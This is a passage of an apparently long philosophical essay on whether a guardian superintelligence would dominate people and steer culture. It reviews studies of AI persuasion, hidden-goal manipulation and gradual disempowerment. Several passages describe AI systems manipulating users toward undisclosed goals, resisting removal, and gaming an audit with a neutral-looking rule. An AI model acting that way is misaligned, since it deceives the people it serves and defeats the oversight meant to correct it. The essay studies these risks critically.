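Luck finds that Sparrow's reasons also apply to God. God's goodness would not take away the power to interfere with us, and consulting us would not help, since we could not remove God from power. We could not look God in the eye as an equal. God is incapable of wanting to do wrong, but philosophers do not usually conclude from this that God is not an agent. Luck points out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope there is no God.

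People who would welcome God's existence have to reject some part of the argument. Luck suggests rejecting the claim that we should want to be completely free, and supports this by describing two futures. In both, a friendly AI helps humanity develop technologies that make people decadent, despite the AI's efforts. To protect their luxury, people decide to attack any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity goes on to destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests and stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates us in it.

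Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, which is the most freedom we can have while something can still interfere with us when that is right. He compares this to parenting, drawing on the philosopher Anca Gheaus. She argues that parents should keep some unchecked power over their children, because removing it would deprive the children of adequate care and intimacy, but that parents should dominate their children as little as possible. Luck uses the comparison only to argue that domination is sometimes permissible, not to claim that adults are like children. His ideal dominator would prevent only some wrongs. It would stop a parent who burned a child with a cigarette, but not one who scolded a child slightly too harshly.

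The comparison will not trouble an atheist who is already glad there is no God. It also omits an important difference. People would decide whether to build the AI and would have to judge in advance whether it would be good, whereas nobody decides whether God exists, and Luck's God is good by definition. Luck himself is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

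In both of Luck's futures, the humans are about to attack others, so stopping them is like stopping the man who pushes people off the cliff. That is a reason to accept a guardian that dominates us, but not to let an AI hold back a diver or choose her songs. Luck does not say how the AI tried to counter the decadence. If it tried to change what people admired, his optimal freedom might also allow cultural steering.

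Defenders of a friendly AI could also reply by drawing on Niko Kolodny, a philosopher whose criticisms Pettit answers in his 2026 paper. Kolodny thinks the real wrong is subordination, having another person as one's superior. As Pettit explains, only individual human beings can be superiors in this sense, so an AI presumably could not subordinate anyone, although the people directing it could. Pettit objects that this view gives goodwill too much weight. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If subordination were the only problem, Torvald's complete goodwill toward her would be enough, and the law would not have to change.

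### Who could contest a guardian?

Pettit's theory faces the same problem with human governments, because a state strong enough to protect people from one another is also strong enough to dominate them. He therefore wants laws that treat like cases alike, separate branches of government that check one another, elections, and the freedom to challenge officials in the courts, the media and the streets. Together these should pass a "tough-luck test". If the state builds a prison near someone's home, she should have good reason to think that she was just unlucky, and that officials could have made the decision without being hostile or indifferent to her.

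A guardian AI whose duties can be changed only by agreement of the major powers would have trouble passing this test. Suppose the powers agreed to count dangerous sports as grave harm. The islanders would have no vote on the change and no court in which to challenge it. They could not attribute the decision to bad luck, because the procedure gave their interests no weight. A citizen of a democratic major power would have slightly more control, since she could vote against a government that supported the change. But even if she helped elect a new government, any other major power could block a repeal. A citizen of a dictatorship, even one that was a major power, would have no more say than the islanders.

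Pettit thinks that people must be able to amend the rules under which a state governs them, but not in a way that lets one group gain power over the rest. He suggests that some changes might need a large majority in a referendum. Under the guardian's rules, the major powers are such a group. They might rarely agree to abuse their position, but Pettit thinks people have grounds to complain about being under another's power, however unlikely it is to be used.

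Kolodny and another critic, Tom Simpson, object that if the people as a whole can control the state, they can also turn on any individual citizen. Pettit replies by comparing the people to drivers. Drivers together prevent collisions by following the rules of the road, but they have no shared plan that would let them attack cyclists. This reply would not work for the major powers, because governments can meet, deliberate and make new plans. They could agree to direct the guardian against almost anyone. Even if the AI had no wishes of its own, they could use it to dominate everyone else.

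Pettit also says that a state does not dominate people merely because they have to live under some state, since nobody designed the worldwide system that makes this unavoidable. That argument would not apply to a guardian, because its founders would have designed it and it would prevent anyone from building a rival.

*Digital Domination* (2025) argues that the use of AI already subjects people to arbitrary power, so this objection may not apply only to superintelligence. In a debate about personalised AI advisers, Queloz warned that they could be used to manipulate people where power is unequal. Lang replied in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025) that his proposed design, if honoured, should rule out interference by third parties. A republican would ask what users could do if the developers did not honour that design.

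### Removable and divided guardians

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a superintelligence that would be easier to contest. It has a limited task, such as watching for threats to human survival, and Rost assumes it tries to do its job. Human institutions have the legal right to suspend or dissolve it, and must regularly decide whether to renew its authority. Rost concludes that it would still dominate people, because a legal right to override it means little without the practical ability to do so.

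Rost contrasts this with a central bank, whose mandate legislators can and occasionally do change. They can judge the bank's performance well enough to know when to act. The overseers of a superintelligence might not understand its decisions, and the system could influence the measures they used to judge it. When an institution dominates people, governments usually replace its officials or limit its powers. Rost doubts this would work when the domination comes from the gap in ability itself, and he thinks Pettit's theory needs new work to explain what contesting such an agent would involve.

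This seems too quick in one respect, because greater intelligence is not the same as power to interfere. A brilliant adviser with no control over weapons, money or media might have little such power. People can also contest decisions they do not fully understand. An islander can see that the AI has closed the cliff and vote to dismiss it without following its reasoning. The more serious difficulty is enforcing the dismissal. A guardian that can stop the strongest armies can probably also resist anyone who tries to remove it, so people would depend on its willingness to step down.

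Several AI systems that check one another might do better, as Rost acknowledges, and Pettit's theory gives this idea some support. He holds that separate agents dominate someone if each knows that the others would back it up, like hostile customers in a café who know they can abuse a stranger together. The mere possibility that they might one day combine against her is not enough. So several guardians watching the same territory could dominate people less than one would, provided they would oppose each other's abuses. A commenter on the night-watchman proposal suggested giving each guardian its own territory, but then no other guardian would oppose it there.

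Even guardians that restrain each other would not put people in control, since a slave with two quarrelling masters is still a slave. People would need to be able to trigger the checks themselves. For example, an islander might appeal to a human court whose rulings the other systems would enforce against the guardian that closed the cliff. This would come closer to Pettit's standard, though the islanders would still rely on AI systems to obey the court. Citizens rely on officials in a similar way, but officials need many other people's cooperation to govern, and a group of superintelligent systems might not.

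### What restraint about culture is worth

If Pettit is right, forbidding a guardian to steer culture does not make people free. The AI could start choosing the island's songs whenever it liked, so the islanders would keep their culture only because it let them, much as the slave keeps his free afternoons. This is a problem for anyone who defends a guardian by arguing that it leaves people free to live as they choose.

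Defenders can reply that the AI's restraint still matters even if it does not make people free. Pettit himself says that freedom from interference is a recognisable ideal and is relevant when two regimes do equally well or badly by republican standards. If two guardians were equally powerful, the islanders would have reason to prefer the one that left their songs alone.

Domination also comes in degrees, and it depends partly on how difficult or dangerous it would be for the agent to interfere. Defenders could therefore try to deny the guardian the means to steer, instead of relying on its promise. For example, the guardian could watch the cliff while the islanders ran the music service themselves. A superintelligence might be able to take over the service, but it would have to do so before it could use it to steer anyone, and people might notice in time to object.

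A guardian could also protect people from domination by invaders and dictators. Pettit supports a strong state partly because, without law, the powerful would dominate everyone else. Someone who already lives under a tyrant might have less to lose from a guardian than Sparrow suggests. But this protection justifies the guardian only if it reduces domination overall, and a single master that nobody can escape or remove may be worse than several that people can resist.

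A guardian AI may also need to refrain from steering culture if people are to have any control over it. Pettit observes that laws cannot keep people free unless those people are brave and defiant enough to assert their rights, and willing to cooperate in controlling their government. An AI that chose a society's stories could weaken those qualities without changing any law. If the islanders grew up on songs about trusting the watcher on the cliff, they might keep the right to dismiss it but never think of using it.

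## How far AI systems already shift opinions and culture

The evidence about how AI systems affect individuals is much better than the evidence about how they affect culture. Researchers have measured, for example, what people say they believe after a few minutes with an AI system, what they do with small sums of money, and how they write and speak. No study has followed a society whose culture was steered by an AI for decades.

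### Writing with a biased assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The rest used a writing assistant built on GPT-3, an early large language model, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. They did not know that the researchers had set up the assistant to praise social media for about half of them and criticise it for the others.

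People whose writing assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to write that it is good for society, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. Each assistant moved opinion in the survey by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The task took six minutes on average and the researchers did not follow anyone up, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

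Some participants, who were paid by the task, probably accepted whatever text appeared, since the assistant had more effect on the posts of those who finished quickly. But it also affected the posts of people who spent four to six minutes writing, and participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5 per cent whole from the assistant. Few of them noticed the slant. When the suggestions supported the writer's view, 10 per cent thought they were unbalanced, and when the suggestions opposed it, 30 per cent did.

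Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end of the task to ask participants what they had believed beforehand, because people asked at the start tend to stick to the opinion they have just stated. The assistant affected these answers too, by 14 per cent of a standard deviation. The effect is small, but it makes an AI's influence harder to detect by asking people whether their opinions have changed. If a person's memory of her old opinion shifts along with the opinion, she will report less change than there was.

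The experiment used a strong slant on a topic about which few people have fixed views. Of the full sentences the assistant suggested, 86 per cent argued for the intended side, and an ordinary assistant would probably lean less. Later work suggests that the effect extends to more contentious questions. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes again moved toward the AI's position, and most participants were again unaware of the bias. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and votes for people convicted of felonies, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which covered the published version in March 2026. Particle.news' summary, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift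 Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept the suggested text.

Reading an AI assistant's suggestions may be enough to shift a writer's opinions. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. People writing with an opinionated assistant stop searching their own memories for ideas and instead judge and elaborate on the ones on the screen. A writer may reject every suggestion and still spend her time thinking about the assistant's points instead of those that would have occurred to her.

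Jakesch and colleagues call this kind of influence latent persuasion. In ordinary persuasion, someone decides what others should believe and writes a message to convince them. A language model may favour an opinion because of the text it was trained on, and can then influence the people who write with it without anyone intending it, although the researchers did intend it in these experiments.

### Out-arguing debaters and canvassers

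Assistants that complete sentences influence people as a side effect, whereas *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that were openly trying to persuade people. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

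To motivate the human persuaders, the researchers offered £1,000 prizes to the best in most groups. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. Some returned for a second round after eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The table shows how far each group moved people's agreement, compared with the control group. The AI figure is an average over the first two experiments.

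| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online panel | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 13.9 |

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Human and AI groups that made more claims persuaded more, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

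This result complicates the distinction between giving reasons and manipulating people. The AI was offering evidence, which is how people are supposed to change one another's minds. But a person who receives 37 claims in a quarter of an hour cannot check many of them, and Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell whether the sheer number of arguments made the case look strong. Some participants may instead have been persuaded by a good argument they had not heard before.

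The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their attitudes, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected a second donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

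So most of the effect of a single conversation wears off, though perhaps not all of it. This is the longest follow-up of persuasion by conversational AI so far, but it doesn't show what happens to people who talk to such a system every day. The effects of repeated conversations might add up, or people might grow used to them. The participants were also paid to give sustained attention to a stranger's arguments, which few people do when a campaign sends them a message.

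Hackenburg and colleagues see two ways persuasive AI could concentrate influence. Those who can afford the best systems could win more arguments. Even if everyone had the same access, the companies that supply the systems could decide which positions their models argue for. The second is closer to the island, where one AI runs the service that everybody uses.

### Persuasion toward a hidden goal

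*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies of what happens when an AI has an undisclosed aim. The studies involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. Some read a set of cards that favoured one option. Others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to promote an option. One version of the instructions also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The other gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

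The table shows what percentage of the people who began on the other side had switched by the end, calculated from Akbulut and colleagues' published counts.

| Topic | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the first two rows, the AI had nearly all of its advantage over the cards even without being told to manipulate. In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8 per cent when it was given only the goal. But the extra tactics made little difference to the outcome, and some may have been counterproductive. People were less likely to be persuaded when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned another group or cast doubt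 on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the AI may have appealed to fear when somebody was already resisting.

A safety test that measured only manipulative language would therefore miss much of the influence. Such language is also hard to count. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to count it, but on a set of hard cases the model agreed with human raters only 57 per cent of the time, while experts and lay people also disagreed with one another.

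The studies measured everything in a single session and used a fictitious charity and products, so they reveal little about lasting change or about people with more at stake. The AI may also look weak on supplements partly because the cards it was compared with there were written as customer reviews, which participants found unusually convincing. Results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States, so a finding from one culture may not apply to people in general.

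### When people ask the AI to decide

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, during one week in December 2025. Nobody hid anything from these users, and many of them asked for Claude's influence. The paper looked for situational disempowerment, which it defines as the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values.

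They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could lead her to think the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure her, without her noticing, to rank economic needs above a forest she cares about. Or she might be short of time and ask it to write her public comment, which might not express what she thinks.

The researchers could rarely tell a person's real values from a transcript, so they mainly rated the potential for each kind of harm. They rated the potential for distorted beliefs as severe if, for example, the AI confirmed a delusion about a government plot. They used the same rating for value judgements if a user systematically handed moral judgement over to the AI, and for actions if she left many decisions to it in several parts of her life.

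Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate cases were more common, and their frequency depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, as did about 5 per cent of those on society and culture and of those on health. For software development, the subject of about 40 per cent of all conversations, the figure was below 1 per cent.

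In most of these conversations, users took the lead by asking whether a partner was manipulative or what message to send, and the AI answered with a confident verdict or a complete script. When users adopted false beliefs, it was usually because the AI affirmed a suspicion they already had; it seldom invented one. Some users sent messages the AI had written and came back to say that the words had not been their own. Signs of an action like this appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations, and signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent.

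People can rate a conversation with Claude thumbs up or thumbs down, and conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of positive ratings than average. Some conversations showed that harm had already happened. In these, users who had acted on the AI's words or judgements and showed signs of regret gave far fewer positive ratings than average. Users who had taken on a false belief still rated the conversation better than average, presumably because they did not know the belief was false. Nobody asked users to rate the conversations again months later.

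In the same kind of feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with the sharpest rise around the middle of 2025. New versions of Claude came out around then, but users may also have become more willing to confide in an AI, and the group of people leaving ratings may have changed. The researchers could not separate these possible causes.

Anthropic could study these conversations because Claude is its own product, but outsiders cannot read them to check the ratings. Versions of Claude also did the rating, mostly of conversations with other versions of Claude, so a blind spot they shared could go unnoticed. In a comparison with human ratings, over 95 per cent of the AI's ratings came within one step of the human's on a four-step scale, but severe cases are so rare that this still leaves room for error. Two of the four researchers work outside Anthropic,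 and the results are not favourable to the company. Sharma and colleagues also published their prompts so that other companies could run the same analysis. The study covers only one assistant, though, and its users may differ from those of other assistants.

The definition creates a harder problem. The researchers found no case in their main sample in which a user had actually come to make value judgements that were not her own. They do not take this as evidence that it never happens, because their method can detect such a change only if the user recognises it and says so in the same conversation. A user who had fully adopted the AI's values would have nothing to report. The islanders of year thirty are in that position, so a study like this would classify them as satisfied users.

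### Shared styles

Changes in how a group writes or speaks are easier to observe than changes in its values. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues gave 118 people in India and the United States writing tasks about their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions pulled the Indian participants' writing toward Western styles. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a paper on gender bias in predictive text, mentions that Indian writers described their own festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms when given such suggestions.

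An AI model can steer people toward Western phrasing without anyone at an AI company intending it. A model trained mostly on Western text tends to assign Western phrases a higher probability, so it suggests them more often. The effect varies between models. *When Stereotypes GTG* also summarises work by Padmakumar and He, which found that people's essays were more alike when the model's suggestions were less varied. Developers could therefore reduce this effect by choosing a model that gives more varied suggestions.

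AI may be changing how people speak, too. Yakura and colleagues examined recordings of hundreds of thousands of academic talks and podcast episodes, and found that people began to use words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more often after its release in late 2022. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts written with AI help, and words also come into fashion on their own. But the timing suggests that habits from AI writing are spreading into speech, perhaps even among people who picked the words up from colleagues.

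Using the word "delve" more often does not change people's values. The Indian study is more relevant to values, because how a person describes a festival can affect what she and her readers think it is for. But the study measured only the writing. Nobody knows whether the writers later thought differently about the festivals, or returned to their old style when they wrote without AI.

AI writing help may also mislead people about what others think. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studies how this help changes the way readers perceive writers and their views. If the same assistant edits a thousand letters about a local issue, a reader could get a wrong idea of what her neighbours think, even if none of the letter writers has changed their mind. Since people tend to adjust their opinions to what they believe others think, that mistake could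 eventually change their own views.

### A loop between people and models

These studies examine only the AI's influence on the person. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu and colleagues consider a feedback loop in which a model learns people's beliefs from their writing and repeats them to its users, who come to hold those beliefs more firmly and express them in what they write. The next model then learns from that writing, and the cycle repeats.

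People and AI models risk counting the same evidence several times. Suppose a few early texts say that diving builds character. The AI repeats this, islanders take its answer as independent confirmation, and their own writing then makes the next version of the AI more confident. The belief now looks better supported, though nobody has learned anything new about diving. If people and models give each other's claims enough weight, a whole population could settle on a false belief this way.

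Qiu and colleagues formalized the idea in a model and tested it in simulations with language models acting as users. They also examined records of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. The variety of ideas in these conversations fell abruptly after new versions were released and stayed lower, as the hypothesis predicts. But the drop might also have occurred because the new versions attracted different users or suited different tasks. And people could bring a narrower range of topics to a chatbot while still discussing as many as before with their friends. The simulations show that such a loop could reduce variety, but the records do not show that it has done so outside conversations with chatbots.

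On the island, this loop would probably preserve the dive. The AI would learn from a village that admires divers and repeat that admiration in its answers, making it harder for critics to get a hearing. The Indian study suggests that if the island is small and its people use a model trained mainly on other societies' writing, their customs would instead slowly come to resemble everyone else's. Both outcomes could happen without anyone wanting to change the island.

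### How culture could drift with no one steering it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that small improvements in AI could eventually cause humanity to lose its influence over the economy, the state and culture, even if no AI seizes power. Two contributors, Douglas and Duvenaud, later worked on the Anthropic study. The paper argues that these systems serve people partly because people influence them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. People also influence them without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

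By this argument, people at first write, perform and pass on all the island's songs. An islander can criticise a song she dislikes, but most songs that suit nobody disappear without anyone campaigning against them, because nobody learns them. Even a harmful tradition depends on people to continue it, so if the dive killed every young adult, the songs about it would soon have no one to sing them.

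Then AI systems begin to produce songs faster and more cheaply, and perhaps better by the music service's measures. A singer who works without AI loses her audience to one who uses it, and later both may lose it to systems that need no singer. Other AI systems choose what to play, write the reviews and keep lonely listeners company. Each step may be sensible for the person who takes it, and anyone who refuses is likely to lose out to those who don't.

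As people play a smaller part, their tastes and needs have less effect on which songs survive. If the service earns money from hours of listening, songs that keep people listening will spread, whether or not they benefit them. Human producers already respond to such incentives, but a capable AI could follow them much further. The islanders might lose interest in diving, take up a more dangerous dive, or end up with something no islander of year one would recognise, without anyone having chosen the result.

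The islanders could try to correct this through politics or by spending their money elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues think these remedies may fail as well, because the economy, the state and culture affect one another. Companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence opinion and law. A state funded by taxes on AI has less reason to listen to its citizens, and AI gives it new ways to influence their culture. People who grew up with that culture may see nothing to object to. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the loss of influence could become permanent, and believe that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough to prevent it.

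This is an argument about incentives, and no experiment has tested it as a whole. It is most convincing where AI replaces people in making, selecting and responding to culture. While humans remain the audience, they keep some control, since a song that bores everyone will still fail. That control is weaker than it looks if the service that supplies the songs has also shaped their taste since childhood.

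The argument rests on the premise that culture has served people fairly well because people took part in it. This is also open to question, since human singers on the island kept a deadly custom alive for generations. Kulveit and colleagues accept that human societies have done terrible things, including genocide. They claim only that dependence on people has limited how far such systems can go and how long they can last.

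### A worked illustration

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little influence a large cultural change might need. Suppose the island has 1,000 people and half of them admire the dive. Every year, 1 per cent of the admirers stop admiring it and 1 per cent of the others start. Five people switch each way, so the share of admirers stays at 50 per cent.

Now suppose the AI's choice of songs doubles the rate at which admirers lose interest, to 2 per cent a year. The rate in the other direction stays at 1 per cent. If *p* is the share of admirers this year, next year's share is

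0.98 × *p* + 0.01 × (1 − *p*).

In the first year ten people stop and five start, so the number of admirers falls from 500 to 495. After ten years the share of admirers is about 46 per cent, and after thirty it is 40 per cent. If nothing else changes, the share eventually settles at one third.

No islander would notice this. In the first year the AI changes the minds of about five people, and each could give an ordinary reason for the change, such as a new baby or a friend's broken leg. A yearly poll of 400 islanders would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, ten times the first year's change. Many years of polls would show the trend, but they wouldn't show that the AI caused it.

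The change would also outlast the songs. If the AI stopped after thirty years and both rates went back to 1 per cent, admiration would take about 34 years to regain half of what it had lost.

The experiments do not show that an AI could have this effect. They measured how far people moved along a scale, mostly within an hour, whereas the calculation assumes that people change sides and stay there. A shift of 1.9 points remained months after a single conversation with an AI, so a small lasting effect is believable. But nobody has shown that such effects accumulate over years or survive when other people push back. The calculation leaves out this opposition, but on a real island a diver's mother might campaign against the songs, or the old divers might start a school. It also leaves out imitation. If people tend to copy the majority, a small fall could speed up, or an established custom could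 resist the AI's influence entirely.

The arithmetic and the polls would look the same whether the AI was steering the island's culture or changing it by accident. To tell which, the islanders would need to see the service's instructions to the AI and how it ranked the songs. In the persuasion experiments, researchers chose which way to shift individuals' opinions, and the effects they measured were short-term. In the studies of Indian writing and academic speech, shared habits changed, but as far as anyone knows, nobody had chosen the direction. No study has yet found that an AI caused a lasting cultural change in a direction someone chose.

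## Whether preventing harm can be separated from steering culture

A powerful AI may not be able to stop a harm without changing the culture around it, although the case for a guardian AI assumes that it can. If an AI ended war, nobody could win esteem in battle any more, and within a few generations the ceremonies, stories and ambitions that surround soldiers would lose much of their purpose. Politics might change too. One commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggested that enforced peace would put states under less pressure to compete economically, which could make it easier to stop people from gradually losing influence to AI.

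Preventing harm can also affect a custom that the guardian otherwise leaves alone. Suppose the guardian on the diving island stops the pusher, keeps raiders away and pulls injured divers out of the channel. The dive becomes safer, so more parents allow it. Without the guardian, conquest or a summer of bad accidents might have ended the custom.

### How duelling ended in England

For centuries, English gentlemen fought duels over insults. Killing a man in a duel was legally murder, but juries seldom convicted anyone who had fought fairly, and an army officer who refused a challenge could lose his standing in his regiment. In 1843 Lieutenant-Colonel David Fawcett died after a duel with his brother-in-law, and the government refused his widow a pension. The following year it revised the Articles of War, the army's disciplinary code. Under the revised articles, a court martial could dismiss an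 officer who sent or accepted a challenge. They also included a statement that it was fitting for honourable men to apologise for an insult and to accept an apology. By the 1850s duelling had nearly vanished from England, and a man who issued a challenge was more likely to look ridiculous than brave.

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues in *The Honor Code* (2010) that laws and moral arguments alone cannot explain why duelling ended, because it had already been illegal and condemned as immoral for centuries. He thinks the decisive change was in what people considered honourable. Newspapers mocked duellists, and duelling lost its prestige once men in trade took it up.

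If Appiah is right, the army was steering culture when it told officers what honourable men do, because it was trying to change what they admired. Other changes were side effects. For example, the elaborate etiquette of seconds, the friends who arranged a duel, became useless knowledge, but ministers probably didn't care about that. A guardian AI could have prevented duels by jamming every pistol, without teaching anyone about honour. Gentlemen would still have had to find another way to prove their courage, and their sons would have grown up admiring something else.

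### Neutral aims and unequal effects

Liberal philosophers have long debated a similar question about governments, which is whether a state may favour one "conception of the good", or view of what makes a life worth living, over another. John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), distinguished two kinds of neutrality. A state is neutral in aim if it does not aim to favour any conception of the good, and neutral in effect only if its policies do not make any conception more or less successful than its rivals. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impracticable, because even a just constitution influences which ways of life gain followers and which die out.

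Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, adds that almost every policy would fail a test of neutral effects. He borrows two examples from Will Kymlicka and others. Dull or unpopular ways of life are harder to sustain under freedom of speech and association than in a society that locks people into them, and expensive tastes are harder to satisfy under a fair distribution of wealth. Liberals do not usually think they owe compensation to the people affected in either case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* report that defenders of neutrality generally mention neutral effects only to set them aside, though Steven Wall thinks they do so too quickly.

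Neutral effects would be even harder for an AI to achieve, because somebody has to choose a baseline to compare them with. One possible baseline is an island with no AI, but that island might have lost a war. Another is the island as it was when the AI arrived, but then any later change would look like damage.

Neutrality of aim gives a much better answer. In case (a), the AI stops the pusher to save the people at the edge. If the islanders later admire ruthless men less, that is a side effect. In case (d), the AI chooses songs so that people will stop admiring the dive. We can tell the cases apart by supposing that the cultural effect never happens. The AI would still have its reason to stop the pusher, but it would have no reason to choose the songs. The same test separates an AI that ends war to save lives from one that ends war to make people gentler.

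The AI might reply that it has no opinion about whether diving is worthwhile and only wants fewer deaths. Patten describes a similar problem with an established church. Legislators might not know whether a religion is true but give it official status to make the state look more legitimate to the majority. Most people would not call this policy neutral, even though the legislators' purpose would be.

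A rule about aims therefore has to cover the means as well as the final purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives a version under which the state should neither justify its actions by a disputed view of the good nor pursue neutral ends by trying to promote some permissible views of the good over others. This rules out case (d), where the AI saves lives by making a way of life less attractive, but still allows the AI to stop the pusher.

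Patten also gives a reason to treat the pusher and the diver differently that does not depend on anyone's aims. He bases neutrality on people's fair opportunity to pursue the lives they actually want, so a way of life that denies others this opportunity has no claim to neutral treatment. A conqueror therefore cannot complain that peace is unfair to his way of life, but a diver, who threatens nobody else's, can complain if the AI works against hers. However, this argument protects people who already want a particular way of life. Most of the people the songs affect have not been born yet, and they will never hold the view of life that the AI treated unfairly.

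Joseph Raz rejected state neutrality. He thought that governments should curb worthless and demeaning ways of life, and that valued parts of a culture may not survive without political support. Someone who agrees with Raz would ask whether the AI is right about diving before asking whether it is neutral. But being right would not automatically permit case (d), because Raz also held that manipulation undermines autonomy.

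### Finding out what an AI is aiming at

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that officials' aims "are not always open to view" and that officials may have several motives at once. Some philosophers therefore apply the neutrality requirement to the reasons officials give in public. That would be a weak check on an AI, which could find a true and respectable safety reason for almost any change it tried to make.

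A capable AI could also foresee the side effects of its actions far better than a government can. Suppose it could arrest the pusher quietly at dawn or, just as safely, in front of the crowd at the diving festival. It knows that a public arrest would discourage people from diving off the cliff for a generation. If it chooses the festival for that reason, it is steering the culture while doing what a guardian should do, and nobody could tell this from watching the arrest.

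Patten proposes to look at the policy itself. Under what he calls neutrality of treatment, a state's policies must accommodate rival ways of life equally. If a state taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15 per cent and those used in another at 25 per cent, it treats the two unequally, whatever the legislators intended and even if nobody changes their habits. A town that opens a field to every team sport on the same terms is neutral, even if softball flourishes while the few people who like cricket never find enough players for a game.

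He describes three ways a state can do this, and each has a counterpart on the island:

- It can leave the choice to general rules, as it does with religious liberty. The music service could rank songs by what each listener asks for.
- It can provide services that nearly everyone needs, such as a fire brigade. The AI could rescue anyone who is drowning, whether she dived or fell off a boat.
- It can support rival activities to a similar degree, by building swimming pools as well as a skateboard park. The service could promote songs about navigators and songs about divers equally.

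An auditor could check some of this without knowing the AI's aims. If listeners request the diving songs as often as ever but the service plays them half as much, the drop needs an explanation. The AI could still get around the audit with a rule that looks fair. If the diving epics last ten minutes, a rule that demotes every song longer than six minutes would demote them all, even though it applies to every kind of song. The auditor would then have to find out why the AI chose six minutes. Tahzib (2019) argues that neutrality has consequential, justificatory and intentional dimensions. An auditor would probably need to examine all three, because an uneven effect shows where to look but not whether it was intended.

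### Protecting a culture without freezing it

Kymlicka's work suggests a better course than keeping a culture as it is, which a guardian might think it should do if it must not change the culture on purpose. He holds that people need a culture in order to choose how to live, because it gives them a "context for choice". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this as the resources people rely on to make sense of their world and the choices it offers.

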